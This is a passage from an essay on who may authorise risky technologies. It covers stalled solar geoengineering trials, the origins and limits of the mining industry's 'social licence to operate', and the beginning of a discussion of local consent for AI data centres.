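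CERN's council had clear legal authority under a treaty, and its delegates represented elected governments. Those governments could also get advice from outside CERN. For example, a staff physicist at the German parliament's research service wrote a paper for it on the black-hole question, *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (Lübbert 2008). But most of the people who would have died in a disaster lived in countries with no vote, and they could not sue CERN in its host countries, where it has legal immunity. Even Germans had limited control, because the other 19 members could have outvoted their government if the constitutional court had ordered it to object.

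## Solar geoengineering trials: experiments stopped by objectors, councils and states

Opponents of solar geoengineering have had more success than opponents of particle colliders, even though hardly anyone thought the trials they stopped could harm bystanders.

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. One method, stratospheric aerosol injection, would spread fine particles about 20 km up, as large volcanic eruptions do. Mount Pinatubo released roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1991, and the world then cooled by about 0.5°C for around two years, according to *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026). Another method, marine cloud brightening, would spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to whiten them. Neither method would remove carbon dioxide from the air.

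Particles sprayed into the stratosphere fall out within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If the spraying stopped suddenly after several decades, the warming it had masked would arrive within a few years, a danger known as termination shock. Spraying might also shift rainfall, so farmers in one country could lose their crops because of a decision made in another.

### Small trials and where they might lead

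None of these dangers comes from a small trial. The dispute is mainly about whether trials make full deployment more likely, and whether that would be bad. The reasoning can be written as:

expected harm of a trial = direct harm + (change in the chance of deployment × net harm of deployment)

The trials described below did almost no direct harm, so whether to allow them depends almost entirely on how they change the chance of deployment and what deployment would do. Suppose, for illustration, that a trial raises the chance of deployment by 1 in 10,000. The trial is expected to cause 1,000 net deaths if deployment would kill 10 million more people than it saved, and to prevent 1,000 if deployment would save 10 million more than it killed. A trial might also lower the chance of deployment by exposing a flaw. Two people who agree about all of a trial's physical effects can therefore still disagree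 about whether to allow it.

Objectors think that trials push towards use because engineers who solve one problem want money for the next stage, and investors lose money if governments don't buy the technology. They also worry that the hope of a technical fix may weaken efforts to cut emissions. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist quoted in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), thinks this worry helped make the subject taboo.

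In *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010), the climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues argued that only near-full deployment, sustained for years, could reveal how the climate would respond, because natural variation would hide the effect of a small release. O'Loughlin and Visioni (2025), in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, see a more modest role for small experiments, which can improve parts of climate models and identify further uncertainties. But those uncertainties also give researchers a reason to ask for larger experiments.

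Supporters of research reply that testing does not commit anyone to use, just as most experimental drugs fail in trials and never reach patients. They also argue that without research, a government frightened by several deadly summers might deploy a method nobody had studied. It is hard to tell from experience whether small trials lead to large ones, because objectors stopped the best-known trials so early, but the researchers' own plans offer some evidence.

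### SPICE: two bathfuls of water

In September 2011 a British project called Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) announced an outdoor test. Its engineers planned to hang a kilometre-long hose from a helium balloon and pump 150 litres of water up it, about two bathfuls. They wanted to know whether a similar system could deliver particles at 20 km, according to the University of Cambridge's *SPICE Project announced at British Science Festival*. Chestney, reporting for Reuters, described a plan to scale up gradually to that height and use sulphates instead of water, so objectors could see where the test might lead.

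Public research councils paid for the project and could withhold the money for the test. They asked an independent panel to apply five criteria, which Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation, lists:

1. The team had identified and managed the risks, and they were acceptable.
2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team had explained clearly what the project was for.
4. It had described possible applications and impacts, and arranged to review them.
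5. It had ways of finding out what the public and interested groups thought.

The panel was satisfied on the first two but wanted more work on the others. The main funder postponed the test for six months so the team could talk to its critics. Meanwhile, environmental groups demanded that the test be cancelled.

The team called off the test in May 2012. The project leader, Matthew Watson, gave his reasons in a statement, which the engineer Stephen Salter (2012) quoted in full in a mailing-list reply. Although Watson found it hard to imagine a more environmentally benign experiment, he said that there were no international rules for such work and that the test felt "somewhat premature" to him, a view many of his colleagues did not share. A year into the project, the team had also learned of an earlier patent application for the delivery system. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* attributes the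 application to two team members, and *A charter for geoengineering* reports that Watson considered the conflict of interest a decisive factor.

Salter, an emeritus professor at Edinburgh, was not persuaded. He pointed out that a patent does not stop anyone doing research, and that the team could have learned a lot by pumping water up the hose without releasing it at the top. However, this would not have addressed objections to the 20 km version.

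### SCoPEx: a balloon flight with no particles

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would have released up to about 2 kg of material, probably chalk dust, from a balloon and measured how the particles behaved. The team described it as "not a test of solar geoengineering per se" (quoted in C2G's *An important opportunity to engage with SAI research governance*), because it was meant to supply measurements for computer models.

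No law required a special review, so Harvard set up its own advisory committee. According to Legal Planet's *Reflections from a member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024), this was the first body established to govern a planned outdoor experiment of this kind, and it "started with a blank piece of paper". The committee could only advise Harvard, but the Keutsch Group, the laboratory in charge, promised not to fly without the committee's approval.

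The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, was to test the equipment. The balloon would carry no particles or device for releasing them. The Keutsch Group noted that more than 300 balloons had flown in the stratosphere in 2019.

Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an indigenous people of northern Europe. In late February 2021 the Saami Council complained in its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large, and warned that the technology carried "risks of catastrophic consequences". In a later *Petition to shut down the SCoPEx project*, the council made an objection unrelated to risk, that controlling the whole Earth, even the atmosphere, was foreign to its people. Campaigners had already written to three Swedish ministers, reminding them that the state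 owned the company launching the balloon (Geoengineering Monitor, *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight*, 2021).

The advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until people in Sweden, including indigenous people, had a proper chance to discuss it. At the end of March the launch company and Harvard agreed not to fly that year. The Harvard Crimson reported that the team was considering moving the flight to the United States, but it never took place, and Harvard cancelled the experiment in March 2024.

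The Saami Council had a good claim to be consulted about a launch from Saami land. It had a weaker claim to decide whether the world should learn more about the technology, since deployment would affect everybody, but Harvard's claim was no better. The SCoPEx advisory committee had to settle such questions while still inventing its own procedures. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, by committee members Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024), recommends standardised or centralised rules, drawn up before anyone proposes an experiment. In *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance*, a former co-chair writes that people on both sides cite SCoPEx as proof that governance cannot work for small experiments. She "completely" disagrees, and regards parts of the committee's work as a foundation for later trials.

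### Alameda: a city stops a sea-salt spray

In April 2024 researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea-salt mist along the deck of the USS *Hornet*, an aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They wanted to check that their machine made particles of the right size for brightening clouds, and did not try to brighten any. The total weight of salt is unclear, but it was small enough that the city's consultants found no measurable health risk to people nearby.

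The researchers had told the public very little in advance. The city of Alameda, which was the museum's landlord, ordered a halt in May, saying the lease did not allow the work. In June the city council voted unanimously against letting it resume, despite reassurance from the council's consultants. The council had relied on those consultants and a public meeting, whereas Cambridge's council had asked a panel of residents to study recombinant DNA for months before it decided.

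The council could reasonably refuse to host researchers who had not been open with it. In July 2025 Politico reported that the same researchers had been planning a much larger trial, which would have sprayed salt water over about 10,000 square kilometres of ocean. This gave some support to people who had feared what the test might lead to. The larger trial would still have needed money and permission, but Alameda's residents had good reason to want to know about it.

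### Make Sunsets: balloons without permission

In April 2022 the American entrepreneur Luke Iseman released two weather balloons in Baja California, Mexico, each carrying less than 10 grams of sulphur dioxide. He had not asked the Mexican government, and the balloons had no instruments to show whether they reached the stratosphere. His company, Make Sunsets, later sold "cooling credits", claiming that each gram offset the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year.

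Mexico's environment ministry announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, citing the lack of notice and consent. The company moved to the United States, and Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that the company was still launching balloons there in 2025. In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded information about the launches. Hester and Segall write that the agency had made no rules specific to solar geoengineering by the summer of 2026.

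US federal law does little to restrict solar geoengineering trials. A 1972 act requires people who modify the weather to file reports with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which has no power to forbid the activity. Government auditors estimated in February 2026 that 78% of initial reports contained at least one error.

### State bans and a permit law in Alaska

Tennessee banned solar geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana did the same in 2025. Florida made some forms of it a felony with fines of up to $100,000, and required public airports to report monthly on aircraft that might carry weather-modification equipment. Hester and Segall found no documented violations, because nobody had been carrying out solar geoengineering there.

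They link much of the support for these bans to the "chemtrails" theory, the false belief that aircraft trails contain secretly sprayed chemicals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) counts 70 ban bills in 29 states in the latest legislative session, one of which became law. People who believe the theory may still be right that nobody should alter the weather without asking. Hester and Segall accept that the wish for oversight is legitimate, but argue that a total ban leaves a state unable to tell a harmless experiment from a dangerous one, or to demand monitoring and disclosure. They propose permits for large releases instead.

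Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough, which has just under 60,000 residents, adopted a permit law on 20 October 2026. That summer, a company had surprised people in the town of Homer by testing cloud seeding, an older technique for producing rain or snow. The law requires anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate there to disclose the plan and seek permission, or face a fine. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026), Craig Segall praises the law, which resembles his own proposal, and says no government had done this before. His claim can be true only of climate interventions, because his paper with Hester explains that western states already license cloud seeding.

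### ARIA and Stardust in late 2026

Britain returned to outdoor trials through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. In May 2025 ARIA announced 21 projects, several of which might include small outdoor experiments. One would lift milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere in a container and bring them back. Another would pump seawater over Arctic ice to thicken it. ARIA requires an environmental assessment and local consultation before any outdoor experiment. The effects must be short-lived, and no toxic substances may be released. An independent committee advises on oversight.

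These rules address much of what went wrong at Alameda. But like the 1976 American guidelines on recombinant DNA, they come from the research funder and do not bind anyone funded elsewhere.

Three Israeli physicists founded Stardust Solutions in 2023. The company is registered in Delaware and has its headquarters near Tel Aviv. By September 2026 it had raised $75 million and wanted governments as customers, according to Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). ARIA's whole programme, by comparison, has £56.8 million. Stardust is developing its own reflective particle, which it calls safe. In January, *Klímavédelem* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Infostart, noted that the company had not published the particle's exact composition.

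In March, IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that Stardust's first outdoor tests might begin as early as April. Critics such as Cornell University researcher Douglas MacMartin thought the company was moving much too fast. In September, Green Prophet still described Stardust as working towards the aircraft that would spread the particles.

Yanai Yedvab, a co-founder of Stardust, says that governments would decide whether to use the technology and that the company would only supply tools and data. He may well be sincere, but Hiar (2026) reports in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* that investors in Stardust and similar firms are betting that the world will become so hot that governments will pay for the technology. Stardust would therefore profit if its evidence led governments to use the technology.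 A similar conflict of interest troubled the SPICE team when the patent came to light.

### Do objectors stop the wrong people?

Many researchers complain that the present system punishes openness. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* observes that experiments visible to the public have met strong resistance and sometimes cancellation, "even as similar efforts advance in less visible settings". In September 2022, for example, Andrew Lockley, an independent British researcher, launched a balloon in the UK that released about 400 grams of sulphur dioxide, and the public heard about it only months later. Ten years earlier, SPICE had given up its plan to spray water there.

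| Trial | Public notice | Material | Who could stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Yes | 150 litres of water | The funders | Cancelled before any release |
| SCoPEx | Yes | Up to about 2 kg of dust | Harvard and the launch company | Cancelled before any release |
| Alameda | Very little | Sea-salt mist | The city, as landlord | Stopped after it had begun |
| Lockley's balloon | No | About 400 g of sulphur dioxide | No dedicated regulator | Completed |
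| Make Sunsets, first launches | No | Under 10 g of sulphur dioxide each | Mexico, had it known | Completed; Mexico then announced a ban |

The pattern in the table is bad because it gives researchers a reason to disclose less. But five cases are too few to prove a rule, and some announced experiments have gone ahead. Australian scientists, for instance, have tested cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef since 2020.

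Opponents can answer that they want to stop the companies too. Hundreds of researchers have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which calls on governments to renounce the technology, end public funding for its development and refuse patents and outdoor experiments. The Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, attacked Stardust's plans as soon as the company announced its largest round of funding. Make Sunsets kept launching balloons in the United States because no agency had clear power to stop it, and allowing SCoPEx would not have changed that.

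This is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't address the practical result that the projects most exposed to pressure are often those that would have published their data. A general permit system would treat universities and companies alike, though opponents of all research would probably still reject it, since a permit also makes an experiment look respectable.

### Could anyone authorise full deployment?

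A city can refuse a sprayer on its own waterfront, but it cannot give permission on behalf of people in India or Brazil, and no existing body clearly can. In 2010 the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to hold back from geoengineering that might harm biodiversity, unless certain conditions were met. Mongabay's *Geoengineering gains momentum but governance is lacking critics say* (2024) notes that the decision is not legally binding and leaves room for small field trials. The United States never joined the convention. In 2019 and 2024, governments at the UN Environment Assembly failed to agree on a resolution about assessing the technology.

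The UN Security Council can bind every state, but its job is to deal with threats to peace, and a single veto can stop it from acting. The General Assembly gives each country a vote, but most of its resolutions are only recommendations.

Recent exercises suggest that a new agreement would be hard to reach. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three two-day simulations in which 35 academics, campaigners and policy specialists played governments and other actors. None produced an agreement on governing stratospheric particles. Players representing states used the vague boundary between research and deployment to protect their own experiments, and other players often ignored the scientists. The participants were volunteers playing roles, so the result is only suggestive. Real governments might do better because they can offer each other money or trade, but they would also have more to lose.

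Without an agreement, the decision might fall to whichever capable state was most optimistic, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports research finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate. This is somewhat reassuring about billionaires using balloons, but less so about a large government or an alliance that believes it is acting responsibly.

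Meanwhile, interest in geoengineering is growing. More than 250 people from six continents attended a closed summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Some supporters argue that refusing geoengineering can also harm people. Greenhouse gases already impose risks on people who emitted very little, and a hot, poor country might reasonably want cooling that a cold, rich one would veto.

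On that argument, such countries have a strong claim to a vote, but not a right to decide for everyone else. A treaty that nearly every country joined could legitimately forbid deployment for a time, since a later generation could lift the ban. Approving deployment would be harder to justify, because after several decades of spraying, people who had never agreed to it could not stop quickly without bringing on the warming it had held back.

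## Mining and paper mills: where the social licence came from and whether it works

Harvard researchers broke no law by planning a balloon flight from northern Sweden in 2021, but they gave it up after the Saami Council and others objected. Mining companies had the same difficulty in the 1990s, when people living near their sites obstructed projects that governments had already approved. Executives said their companies lacked a "social licence to operate".

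### Permits that did not secure a mine

In most of Latin America the state owns the minerals underground, while villages, farmers or companies own the surface. A ministry in the capital could therefore grant the right to mine without asking anyone who lived above the deposit. Joyce and Thomson (2000), in *Earning a Social Licence to Operate*, give the example of Peru, where a company had to submit an environmental impact statement before it could open a mine. But officials held the public hearings in Lima and had to announce them only in the government gazette, so a mine could get its permit before the people living beside it had taken any part.

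Those people bore most of the risk and saw little of the money. Peru had a scheme for returning some taxes to the regions that produced them, but the central government withheld the funds from mining provinces such as Cajamarca. Many villagers also doubted that officials would enforce the environmental laws. In southern Peru and Bolivia they could see the contamination that 400 years of mining had left.

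The spread of democracy made it easier to object, and the internet put remote villages in touch with foreign campaigners. Joyce and Thomson, both consultants, thought that most of these communities wanted a share of the benefits and some control over their own future, and were not against mining as such. The industry already knew that local opposition could shut down a mine, as it had the Bougainville copper mine in Papua New Guinea in the late 1980s.

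### Who invented the phrase?

Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, is usually credited with the idea of a social licence. At a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997, he said that a company needed both a legal licence from the government and an unwritten social licence, which local communities could grant or withhold. According to *The social license to operate* (Thomson, 2019), companies, campaigners and communities welcomed the idea two months later at another World Bank meeting in Quito.

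Cooney was describing a business risk and did not claim that communities had a moral right to refuse projects. In the Canadian Press article *How Social Licence Came To Dominate The Pipeline Debate In Canada* (2016), he calls social licence a "two-track approval process".

Others had used the phrase before him, however. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found the exact phrase in an American doctoral thesis about colleges from May 1996, a speech by a Shell director that June, and a newspaper report that August in which the head of an Australian bank warned that banks had only a tenuous hold on their social licence. None of these sources presented the phrase as new, so Vanclay infers that it was already in common use.

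Vanclay thinks the Tomorrow's Company inquiry, which the Royal Society of Arts ran from 1993 to 1995 into what would make British businesses succeed, probably helped to spread the idea. Its final report used "licence to operate" 14 times, without the word "social", to mean public confidence that a company's conduct was legitimate. Mark Goyder, who led the inquiry, told Vanclay that he had heard the idea in 1992 from Bob Malpas, a former managing director at BP, who said it was common in the extractive industries. The chemical company ICI was also using it by 1993. Vanclay could not establish who coined the phrase.

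Apart from the thesis, these early uses all came from business, and some were defensive. Goyder wrote in 1993 that a company able to show what it was achieving could more easily avoid regulation. Cooney notes in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'* that opponents of mining now treat the social licence as an inviolable principle, and that many people may assume it began with campaigners.

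### Four levels of acceptance

For several years nobody had a clear test for whether a company held a social licence. In 1998 a manager at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel told a newspaper that she and her colleagues had looked for a definition, found none and made one up.

Ian Thomson and another consultant, Robert Boutilier, published a more detailed model in 2011. According to *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate*, it grew out of a study of how far people had accepted one mine over 15 years. The model has four levels, and a project needs something different for each move up.

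| Level | How people regard the project | What would raise it to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld or withdrawn | They reject it | Legitimacy: the company respects the community's laws, customs and informal rules |
| Acceptance | They tolerate it | Credibility: people believe what the company tells them |
| Approval | They support it | Trust: people willingly let the company's actions put them at risk |
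| Identification | They see its interests as their own | None; this is the highest level |

Suppose a company wants to drill near a village. If it asks the village assembly first and keeps away from a sacred site, people may tolerate the drilling. If it then signs an agreement about jobs and clean water and honours it for several years, they may come to support the mine and eventually defend it against outsiders. A broken promise or a spill can reduce that support.

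"Legitimacy" in this model means only perceived legitimacy. The highest level may be dangerous for an experimental technology, because people who fully trust a company have little reason to keep checking what it does.

In *A Measure of the Social License to Operate*, Boutilier (2017) turned the model into a survey. He asked people affected by mines and infrastructure in several countries whether they agreed with a list of statements, then cut the list to 12 that gave consistent results. Vanclay thinks the social licence is only a metaphor and that nobody should try to measure it. A survey could at least show when a company claims support it does not have, but the average score may be good even when a few households suffer most of the harm.

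### What happened at 14 pulp mills

Some of the best evidence that social pressure changes what companies do comes from paper mills. In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) studied 14 mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. All made bleached pulp with the same technology, so engineering was less likely to explain differences in their behaviour. The researchers conducted about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others, and had pollution records for most of the mills. Pulp was a hard test for the social licence because profits were unreliable and customers would seldom pay more for a cleaner product.

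The mills generally did more than the law required. Nine mills in North America discharged, on average, less than 40% of what their permits allowed on two standard measures of water pollution. Some of this was only a safety margin, but managers also spent money on problems that no regulator had told them to fix. One mill, for example, spent $13 million on odour controls. It had been receiving 300 to 350 complaints a year, and had received about 50 so far in the year its managers spoke to the researchers.

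At another company, head-office staff said nobody senior had taken the environment seriously until Greenpeace activists climbed the office tower and hung a banner from it. Between 1990 and 1996 the company's mill cut discharges of oxygen-consuming waste by about two-thirds, although the later cuts came partly because the company expected stricter rules.

Gunningham and colleagues concluded that a company needs three licences: a legal one from regulators, an economic one from investors and customers, and a social one. Each affects the others. In New Zealand, a new law gave residents the right to challenge a mill's permit. One mill then received 169 submissions, and 32 people spoke at the hearings. Managers had to listen, since an objection could delay a new project for years.

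Public pressure also changed the law. In 1988 scientists found dioxins, a group of very toxic chlorine compounds, in shellfish near pulp mills in British Columbia. The public anger that followed led the province to tighten its rules, and in 1991 it ordered mills to eliminate chlorinated waste by the end of 2002. Greenpeace organised a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany, which led some customers to demand cleaner pulp. By 1998 the highest rate of chlorinated discharge from any mill in the province had fallen from 6 kg to about 0.7 kg per ton of pulp.

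American mills made much smaller cuts, but they faced no such rule and exported less to Europe, so the comparison cannot show how much protest would have achieved without the law and the boycott. Nobody can enforce a social licence directly, so protesters have to persuade customers, courts or officials to act for them.

### Where the pressure ran out

Two mills in the same American state illustrate how much depended on location. One had an excellent environmental record. It stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city with a varied economy, in view of office workers and close to several environmental groups. The other was the main employer in a small, remote town and had a poor record, although its parent company was more profitable than most. Both mills had the same regulators and were subject to the same laws. Two mills are too few to prove the point, but most people the researchers interviewed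 agreed that a remote mill in a town that needed the jobs would face less pressure.

Money also limited what companies would do. Champion, an American paper company outside the sample, spent $330 million on its mill in Canton, North Carolina, and cut chlorinated emissions far below what regulators eventually required. Pulp prices then fell, leaving the mill with much higher capital costs than its competitors, and Champion sold it in 1999. A Canadian company invested early in chlorine-free pulp, found that customers would not pay extra for it, and replaced its managing director.

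People put pressure on companies only over harms they know about, which is the most important limit of the social licence for new technologies. Residents near the mills complained most about the smell, which regulators considered minor because it did little measurable damage. Dioxin became a public issue only because chemists had learned to detect tiny amounts of it and people had already heard that it was poisonous. Navy crews in the 1920s had made a similar mistake about leaded petrol.

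The study's researchers could not measure how much pressure each mill was under, and they spoke to activists about only six of the 14. They relied heavily on managers, who had an obvious reason to describe their spending as good citizenship rather than preparation for the next regulation. Still, the $13 million spent on optional odour control is hard to explain without some concern for the neighbours.

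The same three researchers later studied diesel pollution from American trucking companies and found hardly any social pressure on small firms (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009, *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*). People who live near a pulp mill know whose fumes they are breathing, but the fumes beside a busy road come from hundreds of lorries, many owned by firms that residents have never heard of. A data centre's neighbours can also tell who runs it, while a ride-hailing company has a famous name but no single site.

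The truckers also competed fiercely, the best pollution controls were expensive, and the rules were weak. Firms ran cleaner or dirtier lorries depending on what made economic sense in their part of the market. Thornton and colleagues concluded that such an industry was unlikely to improve much without strong, direct regulation. Social pressure may therefore be least useful where many small firms each add a little to the same harm.

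### Nobody issues it and nobody can say when it has gone

In *The Social Licence to Operate*, Breakey (2023) points out that nobody has settled whose acceptance counts, or how many people must object before a company loses its social licence. Acceptance might matter only from people who live nearby, or also from distant groups that care about animals or the climate. Families who need work may welcome a project that other residents oppose because it threatens a fragile landscape. Even when a company has plainly lost its social licence, it is unclear what the government should do.

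Canadians argued about what a social licence meant during their disputes over oil pipelines. David Bursey, a regulatory lawyer, told The Canadian Press that companies used the term to mean goodwill, not permission, while opponents liked to think it meant consent. Chris Tollefson, a law professor, thought a fair process could earn a social licence even from people who disliked the result. He represented two conservation groups at the hearings on the Trans Mountain pipeline expansion, and predicted that the project would probably never have a social licence because the regulator had restricted who could take part and had not allowed oral cross-examination. The project went ahead whether or not it had one. The government approved the expansion later in 2016 and bought the pipeline in 2018, and the new line opened in 2024.

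### Acceptance that a company has bought

Some companies seek acceptance without addressing people's objections. One pulp mill answered complaints about its emissions by offering the town better drinking water, and others ran publicity campaigns in schools. Compensating people for a risk is not always wrong, since Hansson's idea of a fair exchange requires that those exposed gain something, and clean water is a real benefit. But a town that depends on a single employer is in a poor position to refuse, and some residents may call a bad odour "the smell of money" because they need the jobs.

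Breakey adds that the term's vagueness makes it useful for public relations. A company can hold one public meeting and then announce that it has a social licence. A more cynical company may try only to avoid losing one, by working out how much misconduct people will tolerate before they protest.

The idea's history makes this criticism more serious. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, describe the social licence as the mining industry's response to opposition, adopted to protect its own survival. They accept that it made mining companies pay more attention to social questions, but argue that it offered no shared plan for development or way to regain the confidence of the people affected.

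Murrey, Jackson and Volonterio (2023), in *Social Licence to Operate*, go further and call the concept colonial, arguing that it limits what people near a mine can imagine for their future and so discourages them from opposing extraction altogether. This fairly describes any negotiation in which a company will discuss jobs and compensation but never the possibility of leaving. It is less well supported as a general claim, because they reviewed academic writing and did not measure what happened in mining communities, and because Cooney's remark about opponents suggests that people also use the idea to refuse projects outright.

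### A veto for the loudest

Supporters of industry make the opposite complaint, that a social licence gives objectors too much power. Dwight Newman of the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, told The Canadian Press that activists were using the idea to invent requirements beyond those in the law. Breakey shares some of this concern. A noisy minority with friends in the media can be mistaken for the whole community, and nothing obliges opponents to meet the company or look at new evidence. Investors cannot plan if the rules depend on the public mood. New industries may suffer most, because people often accept old ones from habit.

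Another problem with the usual definition of a social licence is that it gives special weight to people who can disrupt a project or make it less profitable, who may not be the people with the most to lose. A dozen protesters on the only road to a mine can do more to stop it than a thousand farmers downstream, even if the farmers would lose their water. The all-affected principle would give the farmers a say because the mine might affect them, even if they couldn't disrupt the project.

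In *The Normativity of Social Licence* (2023), the philosopher Tim Dare challenges the assumption that a company ought to have a social licence. Whether people accept a project is a fact about them, and he thinks it is hard to infer from this what anyone should permit. Acceptance may be one consideration, but it cannot settle the question by itself.

Vanclay knows these criticisms and still defends the concept. He argues that people experience a project's effects differently when they regard it as legitimate, so planners who ignore local opinion will misjudge the harm. In his view, only the community can grant a social licence, a company must keep earning it, and the absence of protest does not prove that the company has one. These conditions rule out most public-relations uses of the concept. A government can't use them to decide what to do when a community is divided, though perhaps a metaphor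 doesn't need to provide that guidance.

A stronger argument for the social licence is that legal permission can be worthless too. Gunningham had earlier studied an asbestos mine where the regulators were so close to the company that they warned it before inspections. Dust levels far exceeded the legal limit, and officials ignored complaints from workers and residents. Breakey thinks that in such cases public pressure may be the only way to make a government look again. Objectors can be wrong or selfish, so their complaints need to be examined, but that doesn't justify leaving everything to officials who may already have failed.

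### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have a firmer claim than a social licence gives them. Under the principle of free, prior and informed consent, a government or company should seek their agreement without pressure, before the project begins, and after explaining what it would involve. International Labour Organization Convention 169 (1989) requires governments that ratify it to consult indigenous peoples before allowing mining on their lands, and normally to obtain their consent before relocating them. Under the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which is not a treaty, states should consult in good faith to obtain consent before approving any project that affects indigenous lands.

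| | Legal permit | Social licence | Free, prior and informed consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | A public authority | No agreed group | An indigenous people, through its own representatives |
| When | Before the activity starts | At any time | Before the government approves the project |
| Source of its force | National law | Public opinion and the power to disrupt | International instruments, and national law where it adopts them |
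| If it is missing | The company may not proceed | The company may proceed, but risks protests, delays and lost customers | The project may breach indigenous rights; the legal result varies by country |

Lawyers disagree about whether these instruments give indigenous peoples a veto or only a right to serious consultation. Governments have been slow to apply them. Joyce and Thomson noted in 2000 that most Latin American countries had adopted the convention, but few had put its promises about mining into practice. Murrey and colleagues regard the consent principle as one more way of managing public outcry.

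It is still much harder to fake than a social licence, because it specifies who must agree and when. Newman, who thought activists were abusing the idea of a social licence, similarly said that describing indigenous rights as part of one diminished them, since they were already part of Canadian law. Breakey warns that companies may talk about their social licence to avoid rules that would give communities legal power.

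The principle protects only indigenous peoples, however, so the residents of an ordinary mill town cannot rely on it. It also works better for a project on identifiable land, such as the balloon launch in Saami territory, than for a change to the whole atmosphere.

### What acceptance can justify

If the people near a mine understand the risks, could refuse without losing their livelihoods, and accept the mine anyway, their acceptance is a good reason to let it expose them to those risks. Acceptance also has an advantage over a thirty-year permit, because people can change their minds when a new harm appears. That is valuable in a technological experiment, unless the harm is permanent by the time anyone notices it.

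Engineers should have to demonstrate that a mine's waste dam will hold, however popular the mine is, because local acceptance is not evidence that the dam is safe. A majority of a town also cannot give away the rights of a family whose well the mine would poison, or accept a danger on behalf of another town downstream. For risks that spread further, a company's good relations with its neighbours are almost irrelevant. Even if every town with a CFC factory had supported the manufacturer, people on the other side of the world would still have had no say about the risk.

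When a company loses its social licence, the government should find out what people object to, publish the evidence and reconsider the permit if the complaint is sound. It should not cancel the permit automatically, because the objectors may be few or mistaken. If the feared harm is irreversible and the government cannot yet tell whether the complaint is sound, it has a good reason to halt the work while it finds out.

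## AI data centres: local consent as a constraint

Unlike a mine, most software has no neighbours who can obstruct it. Artificial intelligence is an exception because companies train and run their models in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need land, cooling, power lines and local permits. A town council can stop a data centre by refusing a permit, but it has no say over the model, which residents can still use wherever the computers are. So when the idea of a social licence spread from mining to AI, it applied first to data centres.

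### Social permission to use electricity

At an event for start-ups in June 2025, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said, "If you're going to use energy, you better have social permission to use it," according to Storyboard18's *Satya Nadella says AI must prove its massive energy consumption is worth* (2025). At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he warned that "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on AI unless it improves health, education, public services and businesses of all sizes, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026).

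The Forum published its own case for a social licence in March 2026, *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*. In it, Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes call public approval "an infrastructure prerequisite" and suggest that companies win it with stable electricity prices, careful use of water, local jobs and waste heat for nearby homes. They quote Nadella as saying that the industry "needs to earn" this permission, but he worded it differently at Davos.

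Nadella was talking about what society as a whole gets from AI, whereas the Forum's article is mostly about people who live near data centres. The article treats opposition as a business risk, as mining executives did in the 1990s. It predicts that companies that win approval will build faster, but does not discuss what should happen if a town hears the offer and still refuses.

### Tucson refuses and the county goes ahead

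Project Blue was a plan for a $3.6 billion data-centre campus on 290 acres of desert outside Tucson, Arizona. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, promised 3,000 construction jobs and 180 permanent ones, according to Western Water's *Tucson rejects $3.6B data center proposal* (2025). That is $20 million of investment for each permanent job. Pima County agreed in June 2025 to sell Beale the land if Tucson annexed it. Beale also offered to be "net water positive", meaning it would pay to save or find more water than the site consumed, according to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*.

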